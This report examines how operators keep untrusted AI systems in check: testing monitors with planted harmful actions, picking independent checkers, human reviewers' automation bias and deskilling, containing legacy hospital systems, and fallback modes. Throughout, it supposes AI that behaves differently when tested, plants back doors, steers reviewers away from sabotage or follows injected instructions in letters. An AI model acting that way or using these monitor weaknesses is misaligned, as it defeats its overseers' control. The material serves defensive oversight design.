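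Testers can evaluate a monitor without relying on the monitored model's behaviour by writing harmful actions themselves and inserting them into the monitor's input. If the monitor catches all of 300 such actions, it probably misses at most 1% of actions of that kind, by the rule of three. However, a hostile model may choose actions that the testers never thought of. A monitor that is a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and respond differently.

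Operators can reduce this last problem by hiding the planted actions among real ones and setting the gate to block the planted ones regardless of the monitor's output. They can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to do. This works for frequent decisions, such as whether to respect a warning, but not for a rare disaster, because the operator has no examples from real use to compare.

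### When a second program adds safety

A checker has to make different errors from the main model, and buying it from another company doesn't guarantee this, as the Google and Writer models show. The operator should judge a checker by the main model's actual mistakes. If the main model got 100 old cases wrong, a checker that catches 80 of them is better than one that catches 60, even if the second is more accurate overall. Giving the checker different information can also help. Two sepsis models that read the same patient record will both miss a symptom that nobody recorded, but a program connected to a bedside sensor might detect it.

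If the main system may be hostile, past mistakes are a poor guide, and the checker should also have as little as possible to gain from letting harm through. A copy of the suspect model is the worst choice, because it may have the same hidden aim or planted defect. A short program that compares drug doses with a reference table has no aims. *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes an option between these two, a proposed AI that takes no actions of its own and only estimates how likely another system's action is to break the rules. The supplier's incentives matter too, since a company that sells both a model and its monitor may lose business if the monitor exposes too many faults.

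These two requirements can conflict with the need for a competent checker. Stronger models understand more of the work, but their errors tend to be more alike, and they are harder to trust. An operator can often avoid this conflict by giving the checker an easier task. For example, a checker needs to understand the database well to judge whether a plan to free disk space is wise. A simple program can instead test whether the database could still be restored afterwards, by trying the restoration on a separate machine without the files the agent wants to delete.

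A narrow check like this won't detect an agent that also copies the customer list. The operator can prevent that by containing the agent, but some work, such as writing to customers, needs outside connections and has no simple test. A person usually has to check such work.

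## Experiments on people as checkers and as replacements

When no program can judge an untrusted system's work, operators usually turn to a person. That person either approves each result, which requires noticing a wrong answer among many right ones, or takes over when the system fails, which requires doing the work without the system's help. Amazon's sign-off rule has people approve results, and Boeing relied on the pilots of the 737 MAX to take over.

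Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the British air force, asked volunteers to spot occasional double jumps in a moving pointer. They began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Someone reviewing an AI system's output also has to doubt the system's plausible answer before looking for a better one.

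### What wrong advice does to doctors

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested this in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

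The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

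The effect was larger in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
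|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. If the radiologists had judged the images independently, the advice would have made little difference, assuming that the correctly and wrongly labelled images were equally hard. Real products usually err less often than this one did, which may make their users less suspicious. A hostile system could also build trust on purpose.

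Neither comparison includes people working without AI, so part of each gap may be help that the participants didn't get rather than harm from the errors. Other experiments suggest that errors do cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

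However, doctors don't always follow bad advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the tool was wrong, but medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did. Training also helped in a simulation of breast cancer risk decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, though this figure comes from only about 20 residents.

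*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, also found no sign of automation bias. Some of the doctors had a chatbot's help with their consultations. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor who copies a correct assessment may write the same note as one who reaches it alone. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the chatbot's wrong assessments the doctors would have caught.

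### Ways to make reviewers better

Explanations have a poor record of protecting people from an AI's errors. In the study of 457 clinicians, highlighting parts of the image to explain the AI's advice gave no significant protection. In the skin experiment, explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are changes from the same baseline, explanations help lay people overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. A hostile system would also write the explanations itself.

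Asking people to reach their own judgement first looks more promising. In the skin experiment, both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a diagnostic system on this principle and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case separately, and the AI then writes a synthesis. An operator who distrusts the AI should leave out the synthesis or have someone else write it, because it gives the AI a second chance to persuade the clinician.

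The drawback is that a doctor who diagnoses every case before seeing the AI's answer saves no time, so a hospital may be able to do this only for a sample of cases or for the most dangerous ones. Another approach is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations, and *From model failure to system harm* cites work in which selective withholding reduced automation bias. This requires some way to predict which recommendations are likely to mislead people.

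Airports use software that inserts fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, to keep screeners alert and measure how often they spot the weapons. The operator of an AI system could similarly plant errors among the decisions a human reviewer checks. Suppose a reviewer sees 2,000 decisions a month, of which perhaps one is wrong. One error is too few to measure the reviewer's performance. If the operator plants 40 more and the reviewer catches 30 of those, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 86%. As with planted tests of an AI monitor, the operator has to stop the planted errors from taking effect, and real errors may look different.

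Reviewing fewer cases can also help, depending on who chooses them. Suppose a reviewer has six hours for 360 outputs. The reviewer could spend one minute on each and catch 20% of the bad ones, or spend ten minutes on each of 36 outputs and catch 80% of the bad ones among them. The second option catches more if those 36 include more than a quarter of all the bad outputs. If they include 70% of them, the reviewer catches 56% overall. If the operator picks the 36 at random, the reviewer catches only 8% on average.

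*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that a quarter of the developers surveyed used AI to decide which parts of a colleague's work deserved attention, and 79% used it to understand the work or guide their review. This is sensible with a trusted tool, but if the model that wrote the code also directs the reviewer's attention, it can direct it away from a back door. The operator should instead choose which actions to review by what they could damage, and add a random sample so that no kind of action is certain to escape review.

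### Twice the output for each reviewer

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. The average active developer's monthly count rose from 21 to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

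The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of code changes also grew. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 made in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the figures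 look like what we would expect if reviewers had no more careful attention to give.

The number of reversals per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of changes, so the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

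The steady reversal rate is even weaker evidence about the reviewers. It may not have changed because the AI wrote better code, the automated reviewers caught the faults, or human reviewers had never caught many serious ones. A reversal also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of patching it, so the rate doesn't count undiscovered security holes. An operator who fears sabotage can learn almost nothing from this rate, because a saboteur would choose faults that stay hidden.

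The company had generous AI budgets and a public target, so its experience may be unusual. Public code projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For contributors who operate fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain all of the difference.

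*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Changes from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. An operator would want the reverse, because developers with little ownership know less about what their changes might break.

### Doctors who lose their AI

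A person who takes over from an AI system needs to be able to do its job. Scientific American reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence on whether they are right, because doctors perform it often and its quality has a standard measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

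Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. This was a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

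This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier, more tired doctors may have found less.

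The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, and still found a drop. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought there were probably other, unmeasured differences, and noted that nobody had reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

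Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may just have changed their habits. The difference matters to an operator because people can probably recover a habit faster than a skill, but patients would be equally badly off on the first day of an outage.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They said this would be harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials were needed to answer the question.

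Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after its removal their adjusted results were about the same as at the start.

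The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The Polish study estimated 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma, also with a wide margin of error. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary.

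A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura agreed that readers should interpret the result cautiously. A Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), even reported better results from doctors who had trained with AI, though it included only six doctors.

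The evidence is too mixed to show that AI generally erodes doctors' skill. It may also understate the danger for the hospital with the sepsis model, where nurses no longer do screening rounds. The colonoscopists, by contrast, still performed every examination themselves, and the AI only marked places to look.

### When a person is a real safeguard

A reviewer first needs enough time, which the operator can check by dividing the available hours by the number of cases. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without review. If the system's output doubles, the operator has to hire more reviewers, slow the system down or openly accept less review.

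The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. A nurse can do little except accept a risk score unless they have also examined the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. Reviewers therefore need this information most for the jobs that rules and tests cover least well.

Refusing must also be a realistic option for reviewers. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that a doctor who overrules an AI and is wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem safer. A sign-off rule has the same problem if refusals delay a project and only refusals need a written justification. The operator could also require reasons for a sample of approvals, and let reviewers stop the system without first finding a manager.

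Anyone who might take over from the AI needs regular practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work or simulations with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, a hospital would need records of about 820 examinations in each period. Most doctors couldn't perform that many quickly, so a hospital can detect a decline across a department much sooner than in one person.

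The hospital could have nurses on one ward screen patients by hand for a few shifts each month without seeing the sepsis model's alerts. The model would keep running, and another nurse would watch its alerts and step in if the screening nurses missed a sick patient. Each disagreement would reveal a possible error by either the nurses or the model. If the nurses miss too many patients, the hospital can retrain them while the model is still available.

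## How hospitals and governments contain old computer systems

Hospitals have decades of experience running machines they know to be unsafe, although most of those machines contain no AI. A scanner can keep taking good pictures long after its operating system stops receiving security updates. The hospital usually keeps the scanner because patients need the scans, and adds compensating controls to limit the risk from flaws it can't repair.

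The danger grows even if nobody touches the scanner. Attackers study each new security update to find the flaw it repairs, according to NHS Digital's *Guidance on protecting connected medical devices*, written for England's health service. This makes it easier to attack old systems that have the same flaw and never get the update.

### How many old systems there are

The *State of digital government review* (2025) from DSIT, the British technology department, counts a system as legacy if, for example, its supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it, or it carries too much risk. Central government organisations estimated that an average of 28% of their technology was legacy, with answers ranging from 10% to 60%. Answers ranged from about 10% to 70% for police forces and 10% to 50% for NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals. About 15% of respondents couldn't estimate their share.

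The 28% figure is older than its 2026 citations suggest. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) repeated it in January, and *ICT* (Murray, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, gave it as a minimum in June. But DSIT had suspended departments' reports on their legacy systems in 2025 because the reports took too much work. As a result, Lloyd (2026), in another ministerial answer, *Government Departments*, could not give a full account of which systems departments had since repaired or retired.

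According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They gave 63 of these the highest risk rating, for problems that were both likely and serious, and had no fully funded plan to repair 120 of the systems.

In *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office examined 69 old federal systems and identified the 11 that most needed modernising. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven had known security flaws. The Environmental Protection Agency could not fix the flaws in its system without modernising all of it.

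Air traffic control is in a worse position, because controllers rely on its systems to handle up to 50,000 flights a day. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rated 51 of its 138 systems unsustainable. The rating means that the FAA lacks the spare parts, money or capability to maintain a system properly, not that the system gives controllers wrong information. GAO singled out 17 systems as especially concerning. The FAA planned to finish replacing 13 of them between 2030 and 2035 and had no investment under way for the other four. One of those four was only two years old, so even a new system can be hard to maintain.

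### Containing one scanner

Suppose a hospital has a CT scanner that runs Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supports. The hospital first needs an inventory. NHS Digital's *Step 1. Identify connected medical devices* tells hospitals to record each device's operating system, software versions and necessary network connections. Staff can find many of these connections by watching the scanner's traffic for a few weeks, but they may miss one that it uses only during its annual service.

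The hospital then separates the scanner from the rest of its network. Disconnecting it completely would be safest, but staff would have to type in every patient's details and carry the images away on discs. A more practical option is to put the scanner in a small network zone behind a firewall, which blocks connections according to rules.

NHS Digital's *Patterns for imaging diagnostic components* advises hospitals to mix kinds of scanner in each zone. For example, a hospital with two CT scanners and two MRI scanners can split each pair between two zones. If an infection disables one zone, the hospital still has one working scanner of each kind. If it had grouped the scanners by type, it could lose both CT scanners at once.

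The firewall should block every connection that isn't on a list. NHS Digital's example is a Siemens CT scanner that regularly communicates with seven other computers, including the image archive and the server that sets its clock. The hospital can also install software that lets the scanner run only listed programs. This suits a scanner because its programs rarely change, but it may not stop an attacker who takes control of a listed program. The hospital also has to involve the manufacturer. For instance, NHS Digital's *Step 3. Apply mitigations to reduce the likelihood of compromise* warns hospitals not to alter USB ports or CD drives without the manufacturer's approval, because engineers may need them for maintenance.

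Connections on the permitted list can still carry attacks, so the hospital can put a filter in front of the scanner to check their traffic for known attacks. Engineers call this virtual patching because it blocks an attack without repairing the flaw it exploits. The filter can't recognise an attack that nobody has described yet.

A one-way data link is stricter than a firewall. It has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no physical path back, so no software fault can reverse it. Power stations can use such links to send readings out of their control networks without letting commands in. The link suits a scanner less well because it must receive patients' details as well as send images. The hospital could still use one to copy the scanner's activity logs to a separate computer, where an intruder in the scanner's zone could not alter them.

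The logs are useful because a scanner is predictable. If it normally contacts seven computers and then tries to contact an eighth, someone should find out why. This kind of monitoring raises few false alarms.

Maintenance can bypass all these controls. Manufacturers often repair scanners over remote connections, and NHS Digital's *Step 5. Understand third party connections* tells hospitals to open these only for specific tasks, never permanently. For an MRI machine that can't run antivirus software, Thukral, writing for hospital engineers, suggests a virus scan after each service, before staff reconnect the machine.

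Finally, the hospital needs a dated plan to replace the scanner. The British government's *Obsolete platforms security guidance* (CESG, 2015) offered its measures as short-term help and warned that they did not remove all the risk of using obsolete products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Obsolete products* allows obsolete devices in exposed roles only for short, managed transitions. GAO expects a plan to include milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what will happen to the old system. Only three of the 11 federal systems it examined had plans with all of these.

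### How containment failed in 2017

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding a ransom. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, so it could spread without anyone opening a file. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts and infected 595 GP practices.

WannaCry locked 34 of those trusts out of some of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still reported disruption. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough, and some depended on systems that an infected trust had shut down. Emergency disconnection caused some of the disruption. It may still have been the right decision for each trust, but a hospital that practises disconnecting can find out beforehand which services will stop.

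The NHS identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry and estimated the true total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled, and five hospitals diverted emergency patients. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1% of the total, but this figure excludes equipment that staff disconnected to protect it. Trusts reported no harm to patients.

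Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so unsupported software was a smaller part of the problem than people often assume. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, and NHS Digital had sent trusts two alerts asking them to install it. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP, which had no patch until after the attack. Trusts could have protected those machines by isolating them, but staff might then have had to work around the missing connections by hand. According to the National Audit Office, better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had installed the patch.

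Most of the right safeguards were therefore available, but trusts hadn't applied them. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems. The attack ended early partly by luck, because a security researcher found a way to stop WannaCry that evening. The figures cover less than a day of spreading, so they are a poor guide to the worst case.

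WannaCry also shows a weakness in the scanner's list of permitted connections. It spread through file sharing, and the Siemens scanner in NHS Digital's example shares files with one of its seven computers. If that computer became infected, the firewall could let the attack through because it would arrive over a permitted connection. The filter might stop the attack, but only if someone had already configured the filter to recognise it.

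### Whether separation works

Eight years after the attack, the British government still didn't know how well its departments were isolating their old systems. In 2023 it had begun an inspection scheme with independent reviewers, but the scheme excluded old systems because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. The National Audit Office concluded that the government had no detailed assessment of the risk from these systems or of how well departments managed it.

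Under the scheme, independent reviewers assessed 58 other systems that departments considered critical, and found widespread weaknesses in keeping inventories, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond to them. A department that doesn't know what is on its network can't reliably separate the dangerous parts. These findings are only indirect evidence about legacy systems, whose owners may take more care because they know the danger.

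The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how well a hospital has isolated its old machines. A low number may mean that the firewalls work, or that no capable attacker has tried. A hospital can learn more by connecting a test computer to its office network and trying to reach each old machine from there. If the test computer can reach 12 of 40 machines that staff believe are isolated, the hospital has a list of faults to fix. The hospital should test carefully, because even a test meant to be harmless can crash some old equipment.

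Separating systems inside a hospital also can't protect services the hospital buys from others. In June 2024, attackers hit a company that ran blood tests and other pathology services in south-east London. Two NHS trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, together more than half of WannaCry's estimated total for all of England.

### Why temporary measures last

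Containment tends to loosen over time. An engineer asks for a new connection to diagnose a fault, and the hospital opens one. The connection is still open months later because nobody is sure what else now uses it. If the hospital opens six such connections a year and closes four, it will have 20 extra connections after ten years, even though each one looked reasonable at the time.

The people who could safely close them also leave. Both of the US Treasury systems on GAO's list use COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer programmers can maintain. In British central government, one in three cyber security posts in 2023–24 was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Temporary staff made up 70% of specialist security architects, who design protections like the scanner's.

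Successful containment also weakens the case for replacing an old system. Suppose a new scanner costs £800,000 and lasts ten years, so each year of delay saves the hospital about £80,000. Containing the old scanner costs £20,000 a year and leaves a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing £3 million, an average loss of £30,000 a year. Delaying replacement by a year therefore costs £50,000 and saves about £80,000, so the hospital keeps the old scanner.

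If the chance of an attack grows by half each year as more flaws become public, waiting costs £65,000 in the second year and £87,500 in the third, when the hospital should replace the scanner. But if nobody updates the 1% estimate, waiting will look cheaper than replacement every year. Managers may even take a year without an attack as evidence that the estimate was too high, although most years would pass without one at these odds.

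The cost of keeping an old system is also uncertain. Murray told Parliament that outdated systems cost about 40% more to maintain than modern ones, while DSIT's earlier review said they often cost three to four times as much. A department could therefore justify either waiting or replacing a system, depending on which figure it used.

Even when departments set money aside for repairs, they often spend it elsewhere. Half of the respondents to DSIT's survey said this happened frequently. The agency that licenses British drivers, for example, moved funds to meet new policy on electric vehicles and delayed its modernisation. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reports that the government has been preparing closer checks on how departments use this money. But in its 2026 plan, as The Record noted, the government tries to manage the risk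 from old systems without replacing them en masse. The plan leaves repair targets to a later document.

Managers also have good reasons to fear replacing old systems. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT Are Years Behind Schedule* examined 16 projects to acquire critical systems, most of which would replace or modernise old ones, and found many at high risk of security threats, technical trouble or budget overruns. The FAA has told Congress it needs $20 billion on top of the $12.5 billion it already has for its air traffic control overhaul, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion* (2026). In 2019 GAO named the ten federal systems most in need of modernising, and agencies had finished three of them by February 2025.

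AI may make replacement cheaper. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) summarises a government letter reporting that AI coding tools completed nine months of work in four weeks when DSIT tried them on old software at the environment department. Someone still has to check the new code, and the people who knew what the old code was supposed to do may have left.

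A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. An airline can't fly an aircraft once the time limit on a defect expires, but a hospital can usually extend its own deadline for a scanner. The hospital could make each firewall exception expire automatically after 90 days unless someone renews it and gives a reason. The scanner's replacement date needs a similar rule, and someone outside the department should decide on any extension.

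### What carries over to AI

An operator can apply much of this to a suspect AI model. It can list what the model connects to, block all other connections, keep the logs where the model can't alter them and set an end date for every exception. The hospital's sepsis model is a good candidate because it needs to read patients' records and send out a risk score but doesn't need email or the web.

The hospital could even put the model behind a one-way link, so that records go in and nothing comes back over the network. Nurses would read the scores on a separate screen. The model could then leak almost nothing, but it also couldn't send alerts to nurses' phones, so someone would have to watch the screen.

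Updates are harder to handle. An old scanner does much the same thing every day, and its flaws stay the same even as more of them become public. A supplier can change an AI model overnight, which may make the hospital's tests out of date. An update can also do great harm without any attack, as in 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of British services and cost the economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion, according to DSIT. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can try each update on a copy first. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital can control only what it sends to the model and what it does with the answers, unless its contract lets it refuse or delay updates.

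AI agents also need the kinds of access that hospitals deny to old machines. NHS Digital lists email, web browsing and shared files among the ways malicious data can reach a medical device, and recommends closing these routes. An agent that answers patients' letters or books their appointments can hardly work without some of them. A firewall can limit which addresses the agent sends messages to, but not what it writes in those messages.

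An agent can also follow instructions in the text it reads, which makes attacks on it harder to filter. An attack on the scanner has to exploit a particular flaw in its software, and engineers can often write a filter that recognises the data used. But an attacker can word an instruction hidden in a letter in many ways, so a filter that catches one version may miss the next.

NHS Digital's *Step 2. Create a mitigation plan* divides safeguards into those that make a successful attack less likely and those that limit the damage afterwards. For an old scanner, most of the effort goes into keeping attackers out. An operator who suspects that a model already has a planted defect, or aims of its own, should put more effort into limiting the damage. NHS Digital's *Step 4. Apply mitigations to reduce the impact of compromise* advises hospitals to restrict a device's access to critical functions.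 A hospital could likewise let an agent that books appointments see free slots and patients' names but not their diagnoses, and cap how many bookings it can cancel in an hour. Staff could then restore a few wrongly cancelled bookings by hand, even if they never found out why the agent had cancelled them.

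## What happens when a service falls back to a reduced mode

If an agent that books hospital appointments starts cancelling them for no clear reason, the hospital can switch it off, but patients' letters will still need handling. With graceful degradation, the agent loses its most dangerous powers first, and staff take over its work in an order they have already agreed.

### Ranking functions and choosing modes

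The hospital first works out how long each function could stop before someone came to harm. Bookings for suspected cancer might wait a day, routine check-ups a week, and replies to general questions longer. The hospital then defines a few reduced modes that it could run with its existing staff.

| Mode | What the agent does | What the mode needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | books, cancels and writes to patients on its own | monitoring |
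| Approval for risky actions | books on its own, but cancels or writes only after a person agrees | reviewers with enough time |
| Read-only | reads letters and suggests actions | staff to make every change |
| Older or smaller model | handles simple bookings | a tested model that still runs |
| Manual work | nothing | trained staff, and records they can reach without the agent |

The hospital should sometimes skip steps on this list, depending on what went wrong. If the supplier has an outage, the approval and read-only modes are useless because there is no model to run in them. If the trouble began with an update, the older model is the natural first choice. If someone may have tampered with the agent, read-only mode still lets it see patients' records, so the hospital should either cut the agent's outside connections as well or go straight to manual work.

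Each change of mode needs a trigger that staff can measure. The hospital might require approvals once more than two in 100 sampled bookings are wrong, and switch to read-only mode after a single unexplained cancellation of an urgent appointment. The plan should also name who makes the change. Engineers using Simplex can prove for some machines that a switch will happen in time, but nobody can prove that for hospital bookings.

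The hospital also has to calculate how much work each mode can handle. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the hospital has 12 clerks, who work a combined 90 hours a day. If 10% of the actions are risky and each takes three minutes to approve, approval mode needs ten hours of clerks' time a day. In read-only mode, at four minutes an action, the clerks could complete 1,350 actions. Working manually, at eight minutes an action, they could complete 675, about a third of the total, and only if they still remember how to do the work. They would use the ranking to choose which actions to complete.

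### Britain's air traffic failure of 2023

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, had both a backup and a manual fallback for the system that processes flight plans. On 28 August 2023 neither could keep normal traffic moving. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

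1. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sent the plan to NATS.
2. The NATS software identified where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did include DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
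4. The software accepted the match, so the aircraft appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived. The system then disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers.
5. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly there for hardware failures. It was a reasonable safeguard against those, but not against a fault in the software they shared. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but Frequentis Comsoft missed that requirement during development.

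The system entered service in 2018 and had processed more than 15 million plans, roughly three million a year, without receiving this combination. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the failure rate was probably below one in five million plans, which would still allow a failure every 20 months.

NATS could still keep flights moving because the controllers' computers held flight data for the next four hours and staff could type in plans by hand. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handled at busy times. The stored data also became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route, so staff mainly updated flights that were already in the air. NATS kept traffic safe by restricting departures.

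| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems fail and manual entry begins |
| 08:59 | An engineer tries restarting the software |
| 10:12 | An on-call specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | First limit takes effect, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:32 | The stored data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers hold a call with the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
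| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting the system didn't help because the computer that forwarded incoming plans still had the bad plan at the front of its queue. Each time engineers reconnected the two, that computer resent the plan and the system failed again. Frequentis Comsoft's engineers understood the link between the two computers better and told NATS to move the plan out of the queue. They estimated they found this solution within 30 minutes of hearing from NATS.

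Restoring automatic processing took one hour and 48 minutes from that first call. If NATS had called at 09:30 and work had gone at the same pace, the system would have been running again by about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored data ran out. The work might have taken somewhat longer after an earlier call, because the tests NATS ran before it called had helped the manufacturer rule out other causes.

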